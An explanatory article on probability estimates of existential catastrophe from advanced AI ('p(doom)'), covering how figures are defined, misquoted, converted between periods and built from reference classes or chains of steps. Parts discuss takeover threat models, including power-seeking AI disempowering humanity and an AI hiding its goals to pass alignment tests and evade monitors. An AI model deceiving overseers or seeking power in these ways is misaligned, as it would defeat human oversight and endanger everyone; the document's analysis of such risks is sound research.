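# Probability estimates of existential risk from advanced AI and the ethics of imposing that risk

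## What a probability of AI catastrophe measures

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to kill or permanently disempower humanity. It is informally called "p(doom)", after the notation P(X) for the probability of an event X. AI researchers, forecasters, philosophers and the heads of AI companies publish estimates that range from below 0.01% to above 99%.

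People cite probabilities of AI catastrophe in arguments about whether to slow AI development, how much to spend on safety research and whether anyone may run the risk at all. The numbers are useful in these arguments only if listeners know what the speaker was estimating, and often they don't. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

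### Degrees of belief

A probability of AI catastrophe is subjective, meaning that it measures how strongly someone believes a catastrophe will happen. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are none to count. Someone who puts the probability at 10% finds an AI catastrophe exactly as believable as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten without looking.

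Subjective doesn't mean that anything goes. A person's numbers have to fit together: nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than "extinction or permanent disempowerment". There is also a test against the world, which forecasters call calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about a tenth of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. The test needs many forecasts, because a single forecast of 10% is compatible with rain and with sunshine. (It also isn't the only thing to want from a forecaster. In a city where it rains one day in three, someone who announces 33% every morning has perfect calibration and helps nobody decide about an umbrella.)

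No one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and many of the people who give probabilities warn that their numbers are rough. Paul Christiano formerly led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. In 2023 he told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Scribner quotes this remark alongside Hinton's own estimate of 10–20%.

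In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to a Russian-language report, Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he used to give a range of 10% to 90% and add that he did not feel well calibrated within it, but later decided that the honest thing was to state the middle. His 50% differs from the 50% people give a fair coin, which is based on a great deal of knowledge about coins and won't change with further thought. Irving has thought about AI for years and still can't choose between very different pictures of how it will go. He does expect his estimate to stay between 10% and 90% until humanity has either survived the development of such AI or failed to.

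Even a very rough estimate rules out some probabilities. Someone who wavers between 33% and 66% really disagrees with someone who says 0.01%. Whether such estimates rest on any evidence is a separate dispute.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction, the simplest of the outcomes that people estimate, means that no humans remain alive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but never again decide what happens to them. In forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least about 10% of the world's people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses that threshold, which means more than 800 million deaths at the present population.

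Extinction is both a global and an existential catastrophe, so its probability can't exceed that of either. Those two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems permanently seized power without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one, so a low probability of mass death does not by itself imply a low probability of existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute treats AI-enabled disempowerment as a separate question for this or a similar reason.

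### The history of the term, and some stated numbers

The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. For years, the forum's readers and AI researchers used it as shorthand and something of a dark joke. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, began to warn the public. Critics soon objected that the term doesn't specify the event, the period or the conditions. Some suggested treating a stated p(doom) mostly as a social signal that the speaker belongs to the people who take the risk seriously.

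By then, company heads were also giving estimates. Fortune (2023) quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the risk that things would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he gave a figure of 25%.

The term reached the general news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote on X in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than even the most capable people. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the number was Hubinger's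 own and that Anthropic had not adopted it. Hubinger said afterwards that the risk from present models is low. Millions of people learned that week that researchers routinely exchange such estimates. People outside the laboratories heard a safety alarm, but inside a laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology".

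The table gives a few estimates from across the range. Comparing them directly calls for caution because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* gives the same warning about its much longer list.

| Person | Number | What the number is for | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so | public statement, 2024 |
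| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI killing all humans within the next decade | CBS News, 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | AI going "really, really badly" | Axios, 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | over 50%, and also 10–20% | "the existential threat" | public question session, 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | about 50% | everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI | Irving, 2026 |
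| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70–80% | p(doom) | interview, 2025 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom) | Scribner, 2026 |

### Four things to fix before estimating

Two people who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% may agree about very little, because the figure depends on the event, the period, the conditions assumed, and whether the speaker is giving only their own impression or also deferring to other people's judgment. Anyone making or comparing estimates has to specify these first.

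**The event.** In April 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for several outcomes. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by smarter systems that those build in turn. He gave 20% to most people dying within ten years of "powerful AI", by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, for 9. He gave 46% to humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. That figure combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other kinds of lasting damage.

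Christiano's p(doom) was 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the definition of doom. One popular list gives it as 50%. The 20% is his estimate for the death of most people, by which he meant more than half, so it is not quite an estimate of extinction.

Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disagree about how likely doom is and about how much of it would be extinction. In 2025 Buterin put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his estimate. Extinction makes up at most 20 of Christiano's 46 percentage points, or 43%, even if every case of mass death counts as extinction. Christiano's overall estimate is far higher, but a much larger share of it consists of futures with survivors.

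In the opening paragraph of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. He then remarks that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is a thousandth of the world's population, and the calculation works only because x-risk here means extinction. If he had included disempowerment, a 0.1% reduction would no longer convert into a number of deaths.

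A probability of AI catastrophe means little without the period it covers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. For a global catastrophe with AI as its immediate cause, the median of their forecasts in September 2026 was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figure for 2100 is 26 times the figure for 2030, although the event is the same.

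Some estimates cover a period that starts when a technology is invented. Christiano's 20% covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so converting it into a probability for 2050 also requires a forecast of when such AI will arrive.

Irving's essay states no condition, but in a post on X he said his 50% applies if someone creates superintelligence. The unconditional probability is the conditional one multiplied by the probability of the condition, plus whatever risk remains if the condition fails, which may be close to zero here. This hardly changes Irving's number, since he expects that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. A reader who accepts his 50% but thinks there is only a 60% chance that superintelligence will ever exist should put the risk at 30%.

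Estimates also depend on how hard people try to prevent the catastrophe, a condition that speakers mention less often. Christiano's 2023 figures assumed realistic efforts. Asked what he would say if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he raised his 15% for human-built systems to about 50%, while complaining that "no effort" is not a fully coherent thing to imagine. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The closer match for that estimate is the 50% for no effort, which suggests hardly any change, although it looks like a doubling next to the 22% of 2023. The coin flip therefore isn't evidence that he has grown more worried, though he may well have, since he also thinks that the risk remains exceptionally high with realistic policy responses.

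Some critics reject the question because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. That is a good reason to ask for a separate conditional probability for each course of action. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know the risk if it does and the risk if it doesn't. A single p(doom) averages the two, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks a slowdown is.

**Whose judgement.** In a 2024 Q&A, Hinton said that he thinks the existential risk is more than 50%, but that other people think it is lower, and that 10–20% is a plausible number after taking into account the views of everybody he knows. Forecasters call the first figure an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered view. A person can consistently hold both, because they may find an argument convincing and still notice that equally able people who have heard it don't.

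The all-things-considered view is normally the better guide for making a decision, but it causes problems when people pool opinions. Hinton's 10–20% already includes his colleagues' views, so averaging it with their estimates counts those views twice. If everyone in a field defers to everyone else, their estimates will show an agreement that no new evidence supports. Christiano told his readers not to defer even to his 15%, the only one of his figures with some connection to his daily work, and to defer still less to the others.

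### How a number changes when people repeat it

Amodei's 25% estimate lost its original meaning within a year. At an event in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't mention extinction or give a date. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a middling future, so he was probably speaking loosely, and "badly" may include many outcomes other than death.

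In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began its dashboard announcement by saying that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, with a link to the Axios report. The Institute itself had supplied both the event and the period. This is understandable, because Axios had explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, and Amodei was answering a question about p(doom). But the Institute then compared the 25% with its expert panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Part of the gap is surely disagreement, but nobody can work out how much from these two numbers, and readers will take all of it for a twelvefold disagreement about one event.

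Hinton's estimate has also been attached to different outcomes. In 2025 TechSpot quoted him as giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "will take over", which he called a wild guess. Axios in 2026 gave the same range as his estimate of human extinction. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, quotes only his "more than 50 percent" sentence from 2024. The label "personal estimates" is accurate, but the entry omits the lower number he gave in the same answer. In September 2026 he commented to the BBC on a fully specified claim, that AI will cause human extinction in the next ten years. He accepted 10% as a reasonable figure and added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill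 Humans* (2026).

Reports can also misstate the period an estimate covers. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly reports Hubinger's number as a chance of extinction "within the next decade". The summary at the top uses "this decade", which would ordinarily mean by about 2030 and is a much stronger claim.

### Converting between periods

Let h be the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, provided that it hasn't happened already. Statisticians call this the hazard. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. If the hazard stays the same, the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − h)^n, and the chance that the catastrophe strikes at some point during those years is what remains:

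P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Solving for the hazard gives h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For 10% over ten years, h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), which is about 1.05% a year. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 there are 74 years, and 1 − (1 − 0.0105)^74 comes to about 54%. (Adding 1.05% seventy-four times would give 78%. That is wrong, because it goes on counting risk in years when the catastrophe has already happened.)

At a constant 1.05% a year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is about 4.4%. A 10% chance by then would require a hazard of about 2.4% a year, so the newspaper's error more than doubles the annual risk that Hubinger's words imply.

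The step from 10% a decade to 54% by 2100 is valid only if the hazard is constant, and many of the people who give high numbers would say it isn't. They expect one dangerous transition, when AI systems arrive that humans can no longer control by force or cleverness. The risk that those systems turn out to be unsafe would be faced once, not every decade, just as a patient with a 10% chance of dying in tomorrow's operation does not face another 10% the day after.

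Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and gives catastrophe a 20% chance if it arrives. The ten-year risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If the same person is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2100, the risk by then is 1 × 0.2, or 20%. It doesn't rise after that, because this person assumes that all of the danger lies in the transition to superintelligence. Someone who assumes a constant hazard and gives the same 10% risk for the coming decade would put the risk by 2100 at about 54%, which is 34 points higher.

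Uncertainty about the hazard itself also lowers the long-run probability. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI poses no danger and that it poses a 20% risk of catastrophe each decade. Their probability of catastrophe in the first decade is again 10%, but their probability of catastrophe by 2100 is about 40% rather than 54%, because they think there is a 50% chance that AI poses no danger. A decade without catastrophe would be evidence that AI is safe, and should lower their estimate for the following decade to about 8.9%.

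The forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard don't fit a constant hazard either. The forecast risk for the first twelve months is 0.01%. Applying the formula to the gaps between the forecast dates gives a yearly risk of roughly 0.14% from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% for the rest of the century. These rates are only approximate because the forecasts are medians across four models, but the hazard clearly rises and then falls, as one would expect if the danger were concentrated around a transition towards the middle of the century.

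People whose main fear is misuse have less reason to reject the extrapolation. If the danger is that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, the risk recurs every year for as long as the tools exist, and defences may or may not improve as fast as the tools do. For these people, a 10% risk per decade reasonably implies a 54% risk by 2100, and any of them who find 54% absurd have a reason to doubt the 10%.

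## Estimating from past cases and from chains of steps

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a forecaster who wants something firmer than a gut feeling can either count past events that seem similar or split the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Both methods let other people see where the number came from and dispute its parts, but the number still depends heavily on how the forecaster sets up the problem.

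### Counting past cases

To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster picks a set of similar cases (a reference class), counts how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate), and adjusts for whatever is unusual this time. For example, someone who wants to know how long a new kitchen will take usually does better to ask the neighbours how long theirs took than to add up the days on the builder's schedule. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this "outside view" is much more likely to give a realistic answer than reasoning from the details of the case. The best forecasters typically start from a base rate, according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*.

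Superhuman AI has no obvious reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff gathers dozens of candidates, from asteroid strikes to car recalls, and works out what each would imply about the chance that such AI causes human extinction. Depending on how he interprets and combines them, the probability by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives a few of his entries, which don't all cover the same period.

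| Past cases | What he counts | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of humans | share of large animal species that died out soon afterwards | 50% |
| Arrival of a great ape species | the same share, averaged over 8 species | 6.25% |
| Arrival of a primate species | the same share, averaged over 450 species | 0.11% |
| Arrival of a foreign mammal predator | rise in a given bird species' chance of extinction | 0.58% |
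| Threatening inventions, by category | extinctions within 50 years | 5% |
| Threatening inventions, one by one | extinctions within 50 years | 0.6% |
| Bioterrorism | chance over 50 years that an attack kills everyone | 0.056% |

The figures for humans, great apes and primates all come from the same extinctions. About half of the large animal species died out shortly after humans reached them. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other great ape has ever wiped out a species, so he divides the 50% by eight to get the average for a great ape, and by 450 to get the average for a primate. Using primates instead of humans as the comparison group therefore lowers the probability by a factor of 450, without any new evidence about AI or the extinctions.

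The right average depends on whether superhuman AI would affect humans as humans affected mammoths, or would be just another clever newcomer, like the gorilla. Anyone who thinks the human case is obviously the right comparison has already accepted that general intelligence gave humans their power over other animals and would give AI the same power over humans, which is a large part of the argument for AI risk.

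Adjusting the starting figure doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two forecasters agree that the evidence about AI should triple the odds of extinction. If one started from the great apes, her odds go from 1:15 to 3:15, and her probability rises from 6.25% to about 17%. If the other started from the primates, his probability rises from 0.11% to 0.33%, so their estimates still differ by a factor of about fifty.

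Past inventions seem a more natural class, but the result depends on how one counts them. Freitas-Groff lists inventions that somebody at the time could reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None did, so a simple frequency would be zero, which is plainly too confident. He instead uses a standard statistical rule that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record, so the estimate after n survivals is 0.5/(n + 1). This gives 0.5/10, or 5%, if he sorts the inventions into nine broad categories, and 0.6% if he counts about eighty inventions individually.

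The record also rules out less than one might hope. If each category had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine. (Arguably the record is weaker still, because nobody could ever have added an extinction to it.)

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of intelligent species, and the next most to known extinction threats such as asteroids and engineered pandemics. The known threats lower his averages considerably. He suspects that these averages are too low for AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident, whereas a system pursuing a goal could keep going until it had finished.

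Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the disagreement remains. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the collection shows what a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. Both points seem right, and the second describes the best use of his table. Someone who puts extinction at 10% has to rely on the animal cases or something like them, while an estimate of 0.01% requires treating AI much like an asteroid. There is a separate dispute about whether any of these classes can justify a number at all.

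Most of his classes don't support a probability of extinction above 50%. They give much higher figures, from about 5% to 60%, for AI's share of the resources that humans control now. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the two sets.

### Extrapolating from small losses to large ones

Insurers use a related technique for disasters that are rare or have never happened. They collect records of smaller losses, fit a curve to them, and extend the curve to estimate the probability of losses far larger than any on record.

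The usual model has two parts, how often harmful events occur and how much each one costs. If N events occur in some period and cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

If events occur at an average rate of λ a year and cause a mean loss of ξ each, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. An analyst with a record of past events can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the years of observation, and ξ by averaging the recorded losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies a model of this kind to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

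The average loss is the part of the estimate most easily wrong. Suppose that most events cause a loss of 1 unit, but one in a thousand causes a loss of a million. The true mean is about 1,000 units per event. An analyst with a record of a hundred events has about a 90% chance of having seen none of the million-unit losses, in which case she will estimate the mean at 1.

To say anything about events that aren't in the record, she has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, which means assuming how fast the probability falls as losses grow. If the tail is thin, as in the normal distribution, losses vastly above the average are practically impossible. In a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, by contrast, the chance that an event causes a loss greater than x is

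P(Z > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss that the model covers and α sets how quickly the tail thins out. Take events that kill at least eight people, and ask how often one of them would kill eight billion. That is nine steps of ten. If α is 2, the answer is once in 10^18 events. If α is 1, it is once in a billion, and if α is 0.5, about once in 32,000. The analyst has to estimate α from small events, and a modest error in it changes the answer by many orders of magnitude.

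Freitas-Groff used a public database of AI incidents to estimate the yearly probability of an incident that kills eight billion people. When he fitted normal or lognormal curves to the number of people harmed, the probability came out as zero. Pareto curves gave between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on whether he counted only direct deaths, added indirect ones, or also added people who suffered repression. The highest estimate amounts to about 1% a century if nothing else changed.

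None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. The database held at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and Freitas-Groff thinks the most reasonable count is below ten. He tells readers to treat these figures with great scepticism. Even a perfect fit would only describe the systems that caused the incidents, whereas the concern is about much more capable ones.

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the mean loss is finite. For a Pareto distribution that holds only if α is greater than 1. They also assume that they can derive the distribution's other properties from a moment-generating function, a mathematical tool that doesn't work for Pareto-type losses. Read strictly, their assumptions therefore exclude the very curves that gave Freitas-Groff anything above zero, although they maintain that the general framework can handle extreme catastrophes. (The number of deaths can't exceed the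 world's population, so in reality the mean number is finite whatever the curve. But that ceiling lies so far beyond the recorded incidents that they give no help in estimating how often AI would come near it.)

They warn against treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen, which the essayist Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Their main proposal is that institutions, rather than extrapolate, should keep moving events out of the last group by writing detailed stories about them.

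Carpenter and colleagues model their proposal on an existing exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. One team would write similar stories about AI, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, so that a frightening story doesn't automatically receive a high probability. An analyst who ignores imagined events, or notices each kind only with probability π, underestimates the expected loss from that kind by (1 − π) × λ × ξ.

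The approach may well reveal dangers that a record of incidents would miss. But it provides no way to check the underwriters' figures, since imaginary events cause no actual losses. Carpenter and colleagues also don't offer a probability of AI catastrophe. An underwriter who had to price a story in which AI kills everyone would be giving a subjective probability, as Hinton and Irving do, but for a much more specific event.

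### Carlsmith's six steps

Decomposition takes a different approach. The forecaster lists steps that would together produce a catastrophe and gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

The best-known example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith asks how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 because they seek power that nobody meant them to have. These systems make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering and persuasion.

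| Step, if all earlier steps have happened | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
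| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last step isn't certain because humans might lose control of the future and the future might turn out well anyway.

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and later raised it to over 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that reviews models of this kind, points out that he didn't publish which steps had changed. Small changes to several steps could produce such an increase. If his first five steps each rise by 10 or 15 percentage points, to 80%, 90%, 55%, 75% and 55%, the product is 15.5%. If they instead fall by the same amounts, it is 1.1%. The higher result is about fourteen times the lower one, yet few people could defend a choice between 40% and 55% for the difficulty of making AI safe.

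This is less of a defect than it seems, because the steps show where people disagree. The essay identifies ten reviews of the report whose writers assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's steps. Two readers who reach 1% and 15% can compare their figures for the six steps and may find that they differ mainly over whether power-seeking AI would go on to disempower everyone. That gives them a specific step to argue about, which the two final figures alone would not.

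### Adding up the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from the other end. They think that people who hear a story of destruction naturally complain that it is speculative, and fail to notice that their own expectation of survival rests on stories that may be just as speculative. So they ask how humanity could survive, and describe four main ways:

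- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, and people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a catastrophe happens only if holes in all four line up.

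Each story has its own difficulty. Recent progress and the money and talent going into AI are evidence against a scientific barrier. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country and company would have reasons to break it. Scarce resources and humanity's plans to control AI give powerful systems goals that conflict with human ones. More powerful AI needs more reliable oversight, but bottlenecks limit how reliable oversight can get.

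To combine the stories, Cappelen and colleagues suppose that every earlier layer has failed and ask how likely the next one is to hold. If the four chances of success are s₁ to s₄, the probability of doom is

P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding after the others have failed, the formula gives a 6.25% probability of doom. Getting that down to 1% requires a 68% chance for each layer. Yann LeCun's figure of under 0.01% requires more than 90% for every layer, or near certainty about one of them. Some people are nearly certain, usually about a scientific barrier, and the formula provides no argument against them, so one can only ask for their reasons.

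These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070. Over the longer period, it is much harder to argue that a scientific barrier will hold, since a shortage of training data might delay AI for decades but hardly for millennia. They count as doom extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI holds political power but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

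The two methods are also similar, because both multiply several numbers below 1 to get a probability of doom. If Carlsmith's first step fails, humanity survives because of a barrier to building the systems, and if his third step fails, it survives because safe systems weren't much harder to build than unsafe ones. The methods differ in the question people have to answer at each step, which probably affects the number they feel comfortable giving.

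### How products go wrong

Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of the steps is correct only if the steps are independent. If two smoke alarms each fail one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, but more often if they share a power supply. The layers of safety around AI may also fail for a shared reason. An AI system that hides its goals well enough to pass every alignment test could probably also hide them from the people monitoring it afterwards.

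Carlsmith estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone badly, as do Cappelen and colleagues, so their arithmetic doesn't treat the steps as independent. The people who fill in the numbers might still do so, because it is hard to fully imagine the situation that a later step assumes. By Carlsmith's fifth step, for example, AI systems have already done roughly a trillion dollars' worth of damage. That suggests that the systems are very capable and the safeguards were poor, which should raise the estimate, but it would also frighten governments into acting, which should lower it.

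A chain of steps covers only one kind of route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure, for example, leaves out people who use AI to make weapons. Such omissions can matter a great deal, since causes other than takeover made up nearly half of Christiano's probability that most people die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes another route, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. This route need not involve a sudden disaster, so it could bypass Carlsmith's fourth step.

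The obvious remedy is to treat the product as the risk from that route alone and combine it with estimates for the others. Two independent routes with a 5% risk each give a total of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Ten such routes give about 40%, so a forecaster can raise the total by listing more routes as easily as they can lower it by adding steps to a chain. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence for every link in every route, and for attention to weaknesses that several routes share. They don't estimate a total.

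Long chains of steps bias estimates downward. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give about 1%, even though 80% seems generous for each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Nate Soares, his later co-author, raised it as an objection to Carlsmith's report. They think people don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough to reflect the success of earlier ones, are reluctant to give any step 98% or 99%, and forget other ways of reaching the same outcome.

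Yudkowsky's example comes from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At a 50% chance for each, the product was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. (A single result can't show that 2% was wrong, but anyone who had imagined Trump surviving the first four stages should have given him far more than 50% at the fifth.)

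Splitting an event into more steps doesn't lower its probability if the forecaster estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. A step with a probability of 64% can become two steps at 80% each, and their product is still 64%. People who don't split an event can overestimate its probability, because a vivid, detailed story can feel likely and they forget that every detail has to come true. So the sensible response to Yudkowsky and Soares is to keep the steps and check their product against a direct estimate of the whole.

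*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* contains such a check, a survey of 42 people with an interest in AI risk. They estimated the probability of each of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then the probability of the catastrophe as a whole. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, and the average direct estimate was 23.2%. For the 14 who described themselves as full or marginal experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimates are higher, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but only by about a quarter to a third. Even that gap may not be a mistake, because if the same people give high answers to every step, the average of their individual products will be higher than the product of the averages.

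The same bias affects lists of ways to survive. Someone who thinks of eleven reasons why AI might not destroy humanity, and gives each a 20% chance of being right after the others have failed, gets an 8.6% probability of doom. At 30% each, the probability is 2%. But the eleven reasons may be variations on two or three ideas, and if the first version of an idea has failed, the next deserves much less than 20%. Cappelen and colleagues limit the problem by using four broad layers and judging each as if the others had already failed. A person who still finds the total surprising can again compare it with a direct estimate and look for the layer that caused the difference.

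### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that building safe systems will be difficult, but he could hardly rule out 10% or 90%. To see the effect of such uncertainty at every step, suppose that a catastrophe requires five steps, and that the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. There are then 32 equally likely combinations of the five probabilities.

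| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% | under 0.001 points |
| 1 | 5 | 0.009% | 0.001 points |
| 2 | 10 | 0.081% | 0.025 points |
| 3 | 10 | 0.73% | 0.23 points |
| 4 | 5 | 6.6% | 1.03 points |
| 5 | 1 | 59% | 1.85 points |

The mean risk is 3.1%, the same as the product when every step is set to its average of 50%. Yet in half of the combinations the risk is about 0.08% or less. The product is large only when nearly every step is high, so six of the 32 combinations account for more than nine tenths of the mean.

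*'Dissolving' AI Risk* applies this idea to its survey. The essay was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic body that had put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 15% and said that an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans. The essay draws a value for each step from the range of survey answers, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of the overall risk. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed this method for another problem. The risk is below 3% in more than half of the results, and the essay's best estimate is 1.6%.

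The 1.6% is less than a tenth of the 18.7% from the average answers, but the difference doesn't come from new information about AI. If the steps vary independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so drawing a value for each step at random from the survey's answers, multiplying the values, and averaging the products over many draws will give about 18.7%. The 1.6% must therefore be another kind of average, one that gives the many low-risk worlds more weight than a mean does. It may describe a fairly typical world well, but it isn't the probability that the catastrophe will happen.

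That probability is the mean. In the five-step example, the world is in one of the 32 combinations, and nobody knows which. To get the overall chance of catastrophe, we multiply the probability of each combination by the risk in it and add up the results, which gives 3.1%. Decisions by expected utility should also use the mean, because they weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose that a catastrophe would lose 1,000 units of value and a precaution that prevents it would use up 10. At 3.1%, the expected loss without the precaution is 31 units, so the precaution is worth taking. Someone who used 0.08% instead would put the expected loss at 0.8 units and mistakenly reject the precaution.

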